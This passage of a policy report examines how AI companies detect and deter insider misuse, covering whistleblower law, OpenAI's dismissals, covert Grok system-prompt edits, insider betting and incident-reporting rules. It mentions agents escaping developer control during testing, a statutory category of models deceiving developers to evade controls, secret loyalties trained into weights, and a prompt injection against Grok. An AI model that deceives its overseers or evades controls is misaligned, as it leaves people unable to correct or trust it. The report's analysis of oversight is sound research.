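| A colleague recalls A saying the chatbot should defend the airline | 75% | Can dismiss A | Claim succeeds | Acquittal |
| Messages show the airline's lobbyist paying A | About 99% | Can dismiss A | Claim succeeds | Probable conviction |

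In the second row, the company can legally dismiss A on the toss of a coin. It could also dismiss the other engineer, and some companies might. Two-thirds of the expected sanction in Section 2 came from the shares an insider loses on dismissal, so most of the deterrent effect depends on the kind of finding that is easiest to get wrong and that nobody outside the company checks.

A prosecutor can't rely on the company's finding alone. The jury needs the underlying logs, and a witness who can explain how the system produced them and show that nobody has altered them since. If an engineer cleaned up the server early in the investigation, even with good intentions, the defence will ask what they deleted. Unlike an employer, the prosecutor also has to prove that the conduct was a crime and that the person had the state of mind the offence requires.

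### When the company holds all the evidence

In nearly every case of covert misuse, the change records, access logs and old model versions are on the company's own servers. An insider who spends a weekend using an unreleased model for private purposes may leave no trace outside the company.

Legal privilege gives the company some control over what it discloses. Privilege protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice, and an internal investigation can be largely covered if lawyers run it. The law firm Debevoise recommends in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that companies consider using outside counsel, partly because this may strengthen their privilege claims. Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a regulator can still demand the logs, but it may have to search millions of entries without the memo that explains which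 few matter.

Legal privilege over lawyers' interviews with employees belongs to the company, not the employees, and management can waive it when that is convenient. Management can therefore give prosecutors the whole file if the culprit is a junior engineer but withhold it if the culprit is the chief executive.

A company may also avoid court to protect its secrets. To convict engineer A, prosecutors might have to explain how the company assembles its system prompt, who reviews changes to it, and which monitor failed to detect the misuse. Judges can limit who sees trade secrets, but a company cannot know in advance how strict those limits will be, and the defence has good reason to seek more disclosure. Quiet dismissal avoids this risk, but it leaves the insider free to apply to another AI company, whose managers may never learn why the insider was dismissed.

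Outside authorities can also struggle to get records from a developer, which delays their investigations. The California suit shows this, although it concerns rogue agents and not a dishonest employee. The Attorney General issued subpoenas about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. He also alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. He sued on 16 November 2026, four months after the attack. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. Both accounts could be true, since a company can publish detailed reports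 and still withhold other records.

Outside investigators get further when a company invites them in. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack, and their report revealed its scale. But the two groups called their investigation brief, and METR says OpenAI redacted some of METR's findings in a later pilot.

Delay makes misuse harder to prove, because logs expire and witnesses change jobs. One American programme encourages companies to report quickly. A company that receives an internal whistleblower complaint and reports the misconduct to the Department of Justice within 120 days can qualify for a presumption that prosecutors will not charge it, as Debevoise explains. It can still qualify if the whistleblower reaches the department first. The incentive applies only to misuse for which the company itself might face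 charges, so a company that is the victim has no such deadline.

### Colleagues as a source of detection

The best-known study of who uncovers corporate misconduct is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. It examined 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, 7%. Employees and the media together therefore exposed more cases than auditors and the SEC, whose job was to find fraud.

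Among the employees whom Dyck and his colleagues could name as having revealed fraud, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure, or had lost much of their responsibility. Money affected whether employees came forward. In healthcare, where a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

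The study is a limited guide to AI companies because it covers only frauds that came to light, mostly by executives misleading investors, and a dishonest engineer is a different kind of offender. But the other groups in the study, such as journalists, auditors and industry regulators, see very little of what happens inside an AI developer before it releases a system. Colleagues should therefore be more important in detecting misuse there, even if the 17% figure does not apply.

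AI staff also have weaker financial reasons to report than hospital staff do. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, but its awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year. The Department of Justice offers a share of what it confiscates. Someone who reports an engineer for reading strangers' conversations will usually receive no award, because there is usually no large penalty to share.

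A report also achieves nothing if managers ignore it. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October 2026. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. According to the letter, the executives answered that slowing the tests down would delay the models' release.

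### What the law protects

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has barred the largest AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. The protection covers reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

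Late amendments narrowed the group of whistleblowers that California's AI law protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which developers must report to the state. That probably includes safety researchers but not a support engineer who sees a colleague snooping, and the snooping would fall far short of a catastrophe anyway.

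The Act is more useful against executives. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and brief their officers and directors on the reports every quarter. If a report accuses one of them, the company must not brief that person on it. This addresses one of the main difficulties in exposing misuse by executives, which is that the suspect would otherwise read the complaint.

*AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), written by whistleblower lawyers, faults the Act for not explicitly letting whistleblowers recover money for lost earnings or distress. It prefers the federal Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. The bill would cover employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal rules, dangers to the public, or security lapses that could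 let someone steal AI technology. A whistleblower who won a retaliation claim could get their job back, with back pay and damages, and the law would override nondisclosure and arbitration agreements.

According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Senator Grassley tried to pass the federal AI whistleblower bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending in early November. A bill can pass by unanimous consent only if no senator objects.

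The clause on security lapses bears most directly on covert misuse, because it would protect people who complain that insiders are too hard to catch. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and gave it to some board members after an outsider hacked into the company. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 over an alleged leak, and he has said the memo was a major reason.

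Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in a court filing under seal. An employee can therefore describe model weights when telling the FBI that a colleague is copying them, but the immunity doesn't cover telling METR, a newspaper or a friend. It also requires a suspected violation of law, and some covert misuse may be legal. For example, an employee who reports a colleague whose only misuse was making a chatbot favor an airline may be unsure whether the law protects her.

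General state law fills part of the gap. Many states forbid retaliation against employees who report fraud, theft or other illegal conduct, and several let them recover damages. But retaliation is hard to prove. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give the example of a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

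SB 53 is meant to make retaliation easier to prove. The employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the usual civil and criminal ones, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But the employee still has to prove the first part, and the emails that would help are on the company's servers.

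### The three dismissed researchers

OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it had "parted ways" with three people, whom the press identified as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Wang. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct in how they handled its research but did not specify what information was involved. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI-safety organisation.

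*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a fuller Journal report carried by Hindustan Times later that month, describes how the inquiry began. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack. The security team asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some researchers had turned on disappearing messages for their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three researchers.

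The two sides agree that Korbak and Balesni were in touch with Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the METR investigation, so some contact was part of his job. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal he sent him. All three fired researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. OpenAI says Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the firings. According to KJZZ, the company also says that the three broke its policies more than once and that their conduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a company statement that refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter"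 the three had published.

Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed what the information was, whether any of it reached an outside organisation, or whether the breach of trust had anything to do with the Astra story. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Wang's case is the least clear, because OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with her access to the email account itself.

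The evidence made public so far would be weak in court. A disappearing-message setting proves only that somebody wanted messages to vanish, and people want that for many reasons. Korbak calls it a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. The messages are gone, so they cannot be used to convict or clear him. OpenAI may have much better evidence that it has kept private, as it says it generally does in employment matters. It could also collect evidence more easily than the police, who would generally have needed a warrant to search the phones.

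If the researchers did secretly pass on model designs, their conduct would meet this report's definition of covert misuse, even if their purpose was safety. If Balesni had the permission he describes, his contact with Greenblatt was ordinary work, not misuse or whistleblowing. The House Democrats call the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal.

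### Does strict enforcement silence the people it depends on?

One argument against harsh punishment for anything that resembles a leak is that it deters people who would report misuse more than those who commit it. Suppose an insider stands to gain $500,000 from misuse, and a colleague who has noticed something odd is thinking of telling an outside auditor. If she sees a 5% chance that the company will take her for a leaker and dismiss her, which would cost her $2 million in shares, her expected loss is $100,000. The same expected loss would not stop the insider, who expects to make five times as much, but she gains nothing by speaking and could easily decide to stay quiet.

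Unexplained punishment makes this worse. If OpenAI had told staff exactly what the three did, others could avoid doing it. Without that, their safest course is to avoid outside safety groups altogether. Korbak says former colleagues tell him they now fear talking to third parties and raising safety concerns, and Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on. These reports come from people with a grievance, and nobody has measured the effect, but they are plausible. Nagin's work, discussed in section 2, suggests that people respond to the chance of getting caught, and every employee has just learned that the company looks at phones.

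The opposing argument is that reporting depends on enforcement. OpenAI says its safety teams see sensitive internal work that requires deep trust. Without that trust, the company would have to show secrets to fewer people, and fewer people would be able to notice misuse. If a safety motive excused any disclosure, thieves would claim one, and investigators have just seen how hard intent is to prove. Colleagues also need to believe that a report will be acted on. Someone who reports a snooping engineer and then sees him promoted is unlikely to report the next one.

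The first argument is mostly against punishing leaks unpredictably, and the second is for punishing them, so they conflict less than they seem to. A company can be both strict and predictable. In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff from METR "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories, such as model architectures, that it considered especially likely to leak. An engineer may think the list is too long, but she can read it before she speaks. Korbak and his colleagues are asking OpenAI for similar rules, which a company with nothing to hide would lose little by writing.

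Clear rules don't help much if the company monitors what staff tell outsiders. In November OpenAI announced that four organisations would place assessors inside it. One of them, Apollo Research, can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story on HeadTopics. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. For now, an employee who suspects an executive of tampering with a model, and who is not on the approved list, cannot tell Apollo without OpenAI finding out that she wants to talk.

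## Does public disclosure deter it?

Disclosure can take three forms. A company can name the insider, which damages that person's reputation and future pay. It can announce the incident without a name, which embarrasses the company and shows other staff that the misuse was noticed. It can also report the incident confidentially to a regulator, in which case neither the public nor the staff learn of it, and any effect on insiders depends on what the regulator does next.

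The worked example in section 2 allows a rough comparison between naming offenders and announcing incidents without names. That insider stood to gain $500,000 and faced an expected sanction of $150,000, with a 5% chance of detection. Suppose that public naming would cost the insider another $3 million in future earnings. If the company named everyone it caught, the expected sanction would rise to $300,000. Announcing incidents without names would also raise it to $300,000 if the announcements led users and colleagues to report enough odd behaviour to double the chance of detection to 10%. Only doing both would deter this insider, by raising the expected sanction to $600,000.

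### The February 2025 change to Grok

In February 2025, within days of Grok 3's release, somebody at xAI added a line to the chatbot's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." An X user who goes by Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the line, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change on X. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" because they thought it would help. He also said that Musk was not involved, that xAI had reverted the prompt as soon as people pointed out the problem, and that the system was "working as it should", since xAI left its prompts open for users to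 see.

He had a point, since outsiders caught a change that the company's own staff had missed or let pass. But The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump, gets briefly censored* (2025) points out that the same prompt included an instruction never to display its contents. Users found the change despite that instruction, which Babuschkin said was only meant to stop Grok from including the prompt in its answers by accident.

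xAI did not name the employee, but Babuschkin described them as a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet." This seems the worst of both worlds. Colleagues could probably work out who it was, the public could not, and the person couldn't reply without identifying themselves. Nolan mentions no dismissal or other penalty.

### The May 2025 change

Less than three months later it happened again. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers people on X. Grok then began answering questions about baseball, video games and HBO by talking about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk had often promoted.

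The change was easy for users to notice. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo she had taken at a dog show and asked Grok "is this true?", and it replied about attacks on white farmers. She told the Associated Press (Newsday, 2025) that Grok made almost the same points every time, whereas a chatbot's answers normally vary. She concluded that somebody had hard-coded the response and made a mistake that caused it to come up far more often than intended. If she is right, the edit was exposed because it was clumsy, and an instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted for months.

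xAI fixed the prompt the same day and published an explanation late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" that violated its policies and said that somebody had circumvented its code review. IT-Online reproduces its three promises:

- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
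- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- A monitoring team would work around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

xAI disclosed neither how the change was made nor who made it, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes. Grok told users that its instructions required it to accept the claim as real, but a chatbot's account of its own prompt is poor evidence. Press reports blamed an employee. The central sentence of xAI's statement, however, says only that a modification "was made", and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide* suspected that this wording protected Musk. The day before, Grok had corrected a post about murdered farmers that he had shared. The article acknowledges that it has no proof,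 and that staff might have been trying to please their boss. It also observes that 3:15 a.m. in California was early afternoon in Qatar, where Musk was about to land, which suggests only that he was probably awake.

Nobody outside xAI can tell which of these explanations is true, which limits what the announcement could achieve. If an engineer acted alone, that person escaped public blame. If an executive ordered the change, the company that executive helps run issued a false statement.

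### What happened to xAI's promises

Of xAI's promises, the one to publish its prompts has lasted best. In November 2025 the company was still regularly releasing the full text of the prompts for its Grok products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

The published record was incomplete, though. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed a code update that accidentally brought back old instructions and ran for 16 hours. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* reports that one of the sentences xAI had blamed was missing from the published history. The company was updating the repository by hand, so an insider could have hidden a change by leaving the public copy alone. Willison therefore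 recommended that xAI make the repository update automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt.

Openness was still useful afterwards. When xAI told Grok to stop searching the web for opinions about itself, Willison (2025) could read the new wording, and a later addition to it, in the public edit history.

Publishing prompts doesn't expose changes made elsewhere. After xAI withdrew the February instruction, Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer than before, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In tests in April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of them, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. The company may have retrained the model or otherwise adjusted its outputs. When someone asked for openness about those controls too, Babuschkin answered "Good point". A secret loyalty would be in the model's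 weights, so publishing the prompt would not expose it.

The round-the-clock monitoring is harder to judge. The July update ran for 16 hours, which is a long time if the team was already monitoring, but xAI may not have finished setting it up. In August 2026 users found that they could make Grok repeat accusations against Musk by writing them in their own profiles. X deleted the posts quickly, but neither xAI nor Musk had made a formal statement when IBTimes UK published *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*. To a reader on X, the incident would have looked much like insider misuse, although it wasn't.

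Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). He left in September 2025 and is suing xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court (Сизов, 2026, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*). Kim's complaints were about the company's priorities, not about a rogue colleague, but a company that relies on outsiders to spot bad behaviour has a greater need for staff who will report it.

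The Grok cases are weak evidence for deterrence. Worldwide publicity in February didn't prevent the May change, but that doesn't show that publicity fails, because xAI announced no punishment and there is no way to know how many other changes it deterred. Publicity clearly sped up the correction and pushed the company into tighter review, so its main effect was to reduce the opportunity to misuse Grok.

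### OpenAI's unnamed trader

OpenAI handled its prediction-market case differently. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told employees about the dismissal in an internal message early in 2026, giving Polymarket as an example of the betting sites she meant. The public learned of it from WIRED in February. OpenAI has not revealed the person's name or what they bet on.

Simo's message reached the people OpenAI needed to deter, those who could misuse its secrets. They learned from it that the company investigates such bets and dismisses people for them. The employee's reputation suffered less than it would have if the public had learned their name.

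WIRED also published an analysis by the financial data firm Unusual Whales, which Slashdot reproduces. Polymarket records its trades on a public ledger that shows the digital wallets but not their owners. The firm flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, based on factors including account age, trading history and bet size. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. Two days after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, another new wallet bet that he would return. It made over $16,000 and never traded again.

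The pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't show that 60 insiders cheated. Thirteen new wallets might belong to one person. A wallet's owner could also be a contractor, a journalist, a friend of an employee or someone who believed a rumour. In the Altman case, newspapers were already reporting talks about his return.

Even a good test for insiders will flag many innocent people if insiders are rare. Suppose that 2,000 wallets had bet on OpenAI events and 50 of them belonged to insiders. A test that flagged 60% of the insiders' wallets and only 1.5% of the rest would flag 30 insiders' wallets and about 29 others, so about half of the flagged wallets would belong to innocent people. These numbers are invented, and the true share could be much higher or lower, but nobody can work it out without knowing who owns the wallets.

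The same caution applies to a later cluster of bets. In December 2025, four accounts together made more than $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Drew, in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, treats this as grounds for suspicion, not proof.

Publishing such figures could weaken deterrence. An OpenAI employee who reads that the company dismissed one person while a data firm flagged 60 wallets may conclude that most insiders get away with it. If every wallet belonged to a different insider, one dismissal would imply a 1.7% chance of getting caught. But the employee also learns that outsiders are studying the ledger and that OpenAI can't delete it. In the week of WIRED's report, the rival platform Kalshi gave gamblers another reason to worry by announcing bans on two people it accused of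 insider trading, according to Gizmodo, although neither worked for an AI company.

### Evidence from workplace safety and data breaches

Two studies from other fields measured what publicity achieves, and both have much better data than the AI cases.

In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson examined press releases by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. In 2009 OSHA began to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty above a cutoff of around $40,000. A workplace fined slightly more than the cutoff is probably much like one fined slightly less, but only the first gets a press release. Johnson could therefore compare what happened at workplaces near each and attribute the difference to the publicity.

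After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. His evidence suggests that employers feared their own workers might complain, organise or leave if they read about dangerous conditions nearby.

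*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, found a much smaller effect. At different times, American states adopted laws requiring companies to tell customers when their personal data had been lost or stolen. The study used identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare states before and after adoption. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Warned customers may have been more likely to report a theft, which would hide part of the benefit. They could also protect themselves by freezing their credit, so some of the reduction may not come from deterrence.

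These studies concern companies that tolerated hazards and criminals who stole data from outside, and an engineer who secretly edits a prompt resembles neither. The Johnson study suggests that publicity about one developer could lead others to tighten their access controls, because there are few large developers and their managers follow each other's scandals. Developers also compete for the same researchers, who can leave easily, and this resembles the pressure from workers that Johnson thinks led employers to act.

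A small piece of evidence suggests otherwise. Six months after xAI's second scandal, the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta published none of the system prompts for their main models. The two companies may have improved their internal reviews without announcing it, but they didn't copy xAI's most visible remedy.

OSHA's press releases also reported facts established by a government inspector, named the employer and announced a fine, whereas xAI investigated itself, named nobody and reported no penalty. The 210 figure is therefore little evidence of how much an announcement like xAI's deters, and better evidence of what might happen if a regulator with access to the logs published its findings about a developer.

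The breach laws are the closest parallel when an insider snoops on users. A company that must tell users when an employee has read their conversations has a strong reason to restrict access to those conversations. Even so, a reduction of about 6% is modest.

### What developers have to report

Recent laws require developers to report incidents, mostly in confidence to a government office. None of the main AI rules applied when somebody changed Grok's prompt in 2025.

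California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026), allows 72 hours (Kwon and Casper, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which binds only companies that sign it, allows between 2 and 15 days depending on the harm.

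These deadlines matter less than what counts as an incident. SB 53 lists four kinds:

1. unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, in the Act's narrow sense described in section 3
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

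None of these lists covers a Grok-style edit, because the system prompt is not part of the weights, nobody was hurt, and a person rather than the model evaded the controls. More surprisingly, an employee who secretly copied the weights and sold them to a foreign government wouldn't trigger a report until somebody was injured, and neither would an engineer who trained a secret loyalty into a model. The Act does require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against theft or modification by insiders, but it doesn't make such theft or modification reportable on its own.

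New York's final text is substantially identical to California's, according to Delaney and colleagues, so the answer in New York is probably the same. The version the legislature passed in 2025 was broader. It covered unauthorised use of a model and failures of the controls on who can modify one, but only if the incident was evidence of a greater risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Grok's prompt would not have met that condition either.

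The EU rules go further. The Code counts the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days even if no one has been hurt. A hidden prompt change could also be reportable, within 15 days, if it led to a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A lawyer could argue that a chatbot spreading racial propaganda to millions meets that test, but one that quietly favours an airline would not.

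Snooping on users falls under data-protection law instead. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally requires a company to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning that somebody has accessed personal data without authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected.

| Rule | Deadline | Hidden prompt change | Copying weights | Reading a user's chats |
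|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | No | Only if it causes death or injury | No |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Probably not | Probably only if it causes death or injury | Probably not |
| EU Code | 2 to 15 days | Only if it breaches fundamental-rights law | Yes, within 5 days | Unlikely |
| GDPR | 72 hours | No | No, unless personal data goes too | Usually |

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Kwon and Casper object that the regulator gets a summary without the test data behind it, cannot independently check it, and has to rely on terms the laws do not define, such as using a model "extensively".

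Regulators would learn little about a prompt change from the summaries unless the developer volunteered the information. Even the stricter reporting standard that Delaney and colleagues propose treats an updated system prompt as a minor change that doesn't require a new report on its own. But it does call for developers to list staff who violated security protocols, whether or not they meant harm. Under that standard, if a similar edit affected a powerful internal model, the report might omit the edit but should include the evasion of review, which is the more useful fact to know about insider misuse.

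### Why companies don't name people

A company that names an employee wrongly may face a lawsuit. In an English defamation case, it would have to prove that its accusation was substantially true. American law protects the speaker more, but a false accusation of misconduct at work is still a common reason to sue. In the airline example in section 3, the company could dismiss engineer A on evidence that indicated a 50% chance of guilt. If it published names on the same evidence, it would defame an innocent person half the time.

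Privacy law also limits disclosure. Under the GDPR, a company needs a lawful basis to publish an employee's name and faces stricter rules on information about criminal offences. Delaney and colleagues recommend publishing aggregate figures on insider investigations, as far as employment and privacy law allow.

Publicity can also damage a prosecution. In England, once the police have arrested a suspect, publishing something that seriously risks prejudicing the trial may be contempt of court. American courts give speakers more freedom and rely more on questioning jurors about bias. In either country, a company that publishes its evidence shows the suspect and any accomplice what investigators have found.

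Prosecutors face fewer of these problems. The Department of Justice identified Abdulrahman Alfozan when it charged him, and anyone can accurately report a court filing with little legal risk. So the public usually learns an insider's name through a prosecution. A company that wants the deterrent effect of naming may have to go to the police, and if the misuse is not a crime, the name will probably stay private.

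### The incentive not to look

A duty to publish every incident can discourage a company from looking for incidents, just as heavy fines can. Suppose monitoring costs a developer $1 million a year and has a 10% chance of uncovering misuse, and stopping the misuse early would save $15 million. The expected saving is $1.5 million, so the monitoring is worth the money. Now suppose the developer must announce whatever it finds, and the announcement would cost it $8 million in lost customers and bad press. The expected benefit falls to $700,000, which is less than the monitoring costs, so a developer that considers only money would cancel it.

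Confidential reporting can preserve a developer's incentive to monitor. If a private report costs $2 million in legal fees and staff time, the expected benefit of monitoring is $1.3 million, and the developer keeps monitoring. The incentive can also survive if outsiders might find the misuse anyway. If users would discover half of all incidents whatever the developer did, it would have borne half of the $8 million cost in any case. The expected benefit of monitoring is then $1.1 million, which is just enough to justify it.

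Users saw Grok's behaviour within hours, so xAI gained little by keeping quiet. They would see nothing if an employee used an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack. Kwon and Casper make the general point that companies often improve a public system when its problems become visible, but customers, journalists and competitors get no such signals from internal use. Publicity is therefore weakest as a deterrent to the most dangerous misuse, which would happen internally.

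A reporting deadline that starts on discovery does little to make a company look for misuse, because a company that never discovers any never has to report it. As with fines, the remedy is a separate penalty for failing to look. A company that does discover misuse may still be tempted to hide it, as Uber hid a 2016 data breach.

### How much to keep confidential

Delaney and colleagues propose a confidential annex (see section 1) that would let only developers and regulators see details of insider defences. They compare it to reports of penetration tests, in which a company hires people to break into its systems. Companies rarely publish these reports. Delaney and colleagues also want developers to consider whether a misbehaving AI system might read whatever the developers release.

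There is also a good case for openness. Monitoring deters only staff who know about it, and some of them built it, so secrecy may do more to keep the public uninformed than to prevent misconduct by engineers. Secrecy also leaves the regulator as the only outside check. Delaney and colleagues accept that reporting is useful only to the extent that the regulator can assess it, and Kwon and Casper doubt that regulators can verify what they receive. In both Grok cases, members of the public raised the alarm.

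The disagreement is mostly about which details to publish. As with the messages to staff in section 2, a developer could publish outcomes, such as dismissals for reading users' chats, and keep alert thresholds confidential.

California will partly do this. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incident reports it receives. But since the Act's definition leaves out nearly all insider misuse, the summary will probably contain almost nothing about it. Developers could themselves publish how many employees they investigated for abusing their access each year, how many they dismissed and how many they referred to the police. Outsiders would still struggle to tell whether a count of zero meant that the staff behaved well or that nobody checked.

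## Is it a crime to misuse a system one is allowed to use?

Often it isn't, at least under the main American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. The act punishes people who get into parts of a computer that are closed to them or who damage computers. An insider who uses a valid login for a bad purpose may do neither.

This gap weakens deterrence. In the worked example in section 2, the risk of conviction accounted for $50,000 of the expected sanction. If no offence covers what the insider did, that $50,000 drops to zero, and nothing is left to deter someone who has already sold their shares and is about to resign.

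### The Act's main offences

The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* (2015) contains the text of the Act. Three of its ideas matter most for insiders:

1. **Access without authorisation.** It is a crime to get into a computer without permission and obtain information from it. This mainly covers outside hackers, but it also covers former employees whose access the company has cancelled.
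2. **Exceeding authorised access.** It is also a crime to log in with permission and then obtain information that one is "not entitled so to obtain". Courts argued for years about what this means.
3. **Damage without authorisation.** It is a crime to send a program, code or command knowingly and thereby cause damage on purpose, without permission to do so. The offender's access can be entirely lawful. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

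The first two carry up to a year in prison for a first offence, or five years if the offender acted for gain, was furthering another crime, or took information worth more than $5,000. Intentional damage carries up to ten years if it causes losses of at least $5,000 in a year, or certain other harms such as a threat to public safety.

A separate fraud clause, with a maximum sentence of five years, covers people who use unauthorised or excessive access to defraud someone of something valuable. It exempts people who gained only computer time worth $5,000 or less in a year. A long private job on an unreleased model could easily cost more than that, but prosecutors would still have to show that the insider's access was unauthorised or excessive.

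### Employees with a bad purpose

For about fifteen years, American appeals courts disagreed about whether an employee's motive could turn permitted access into a crime.

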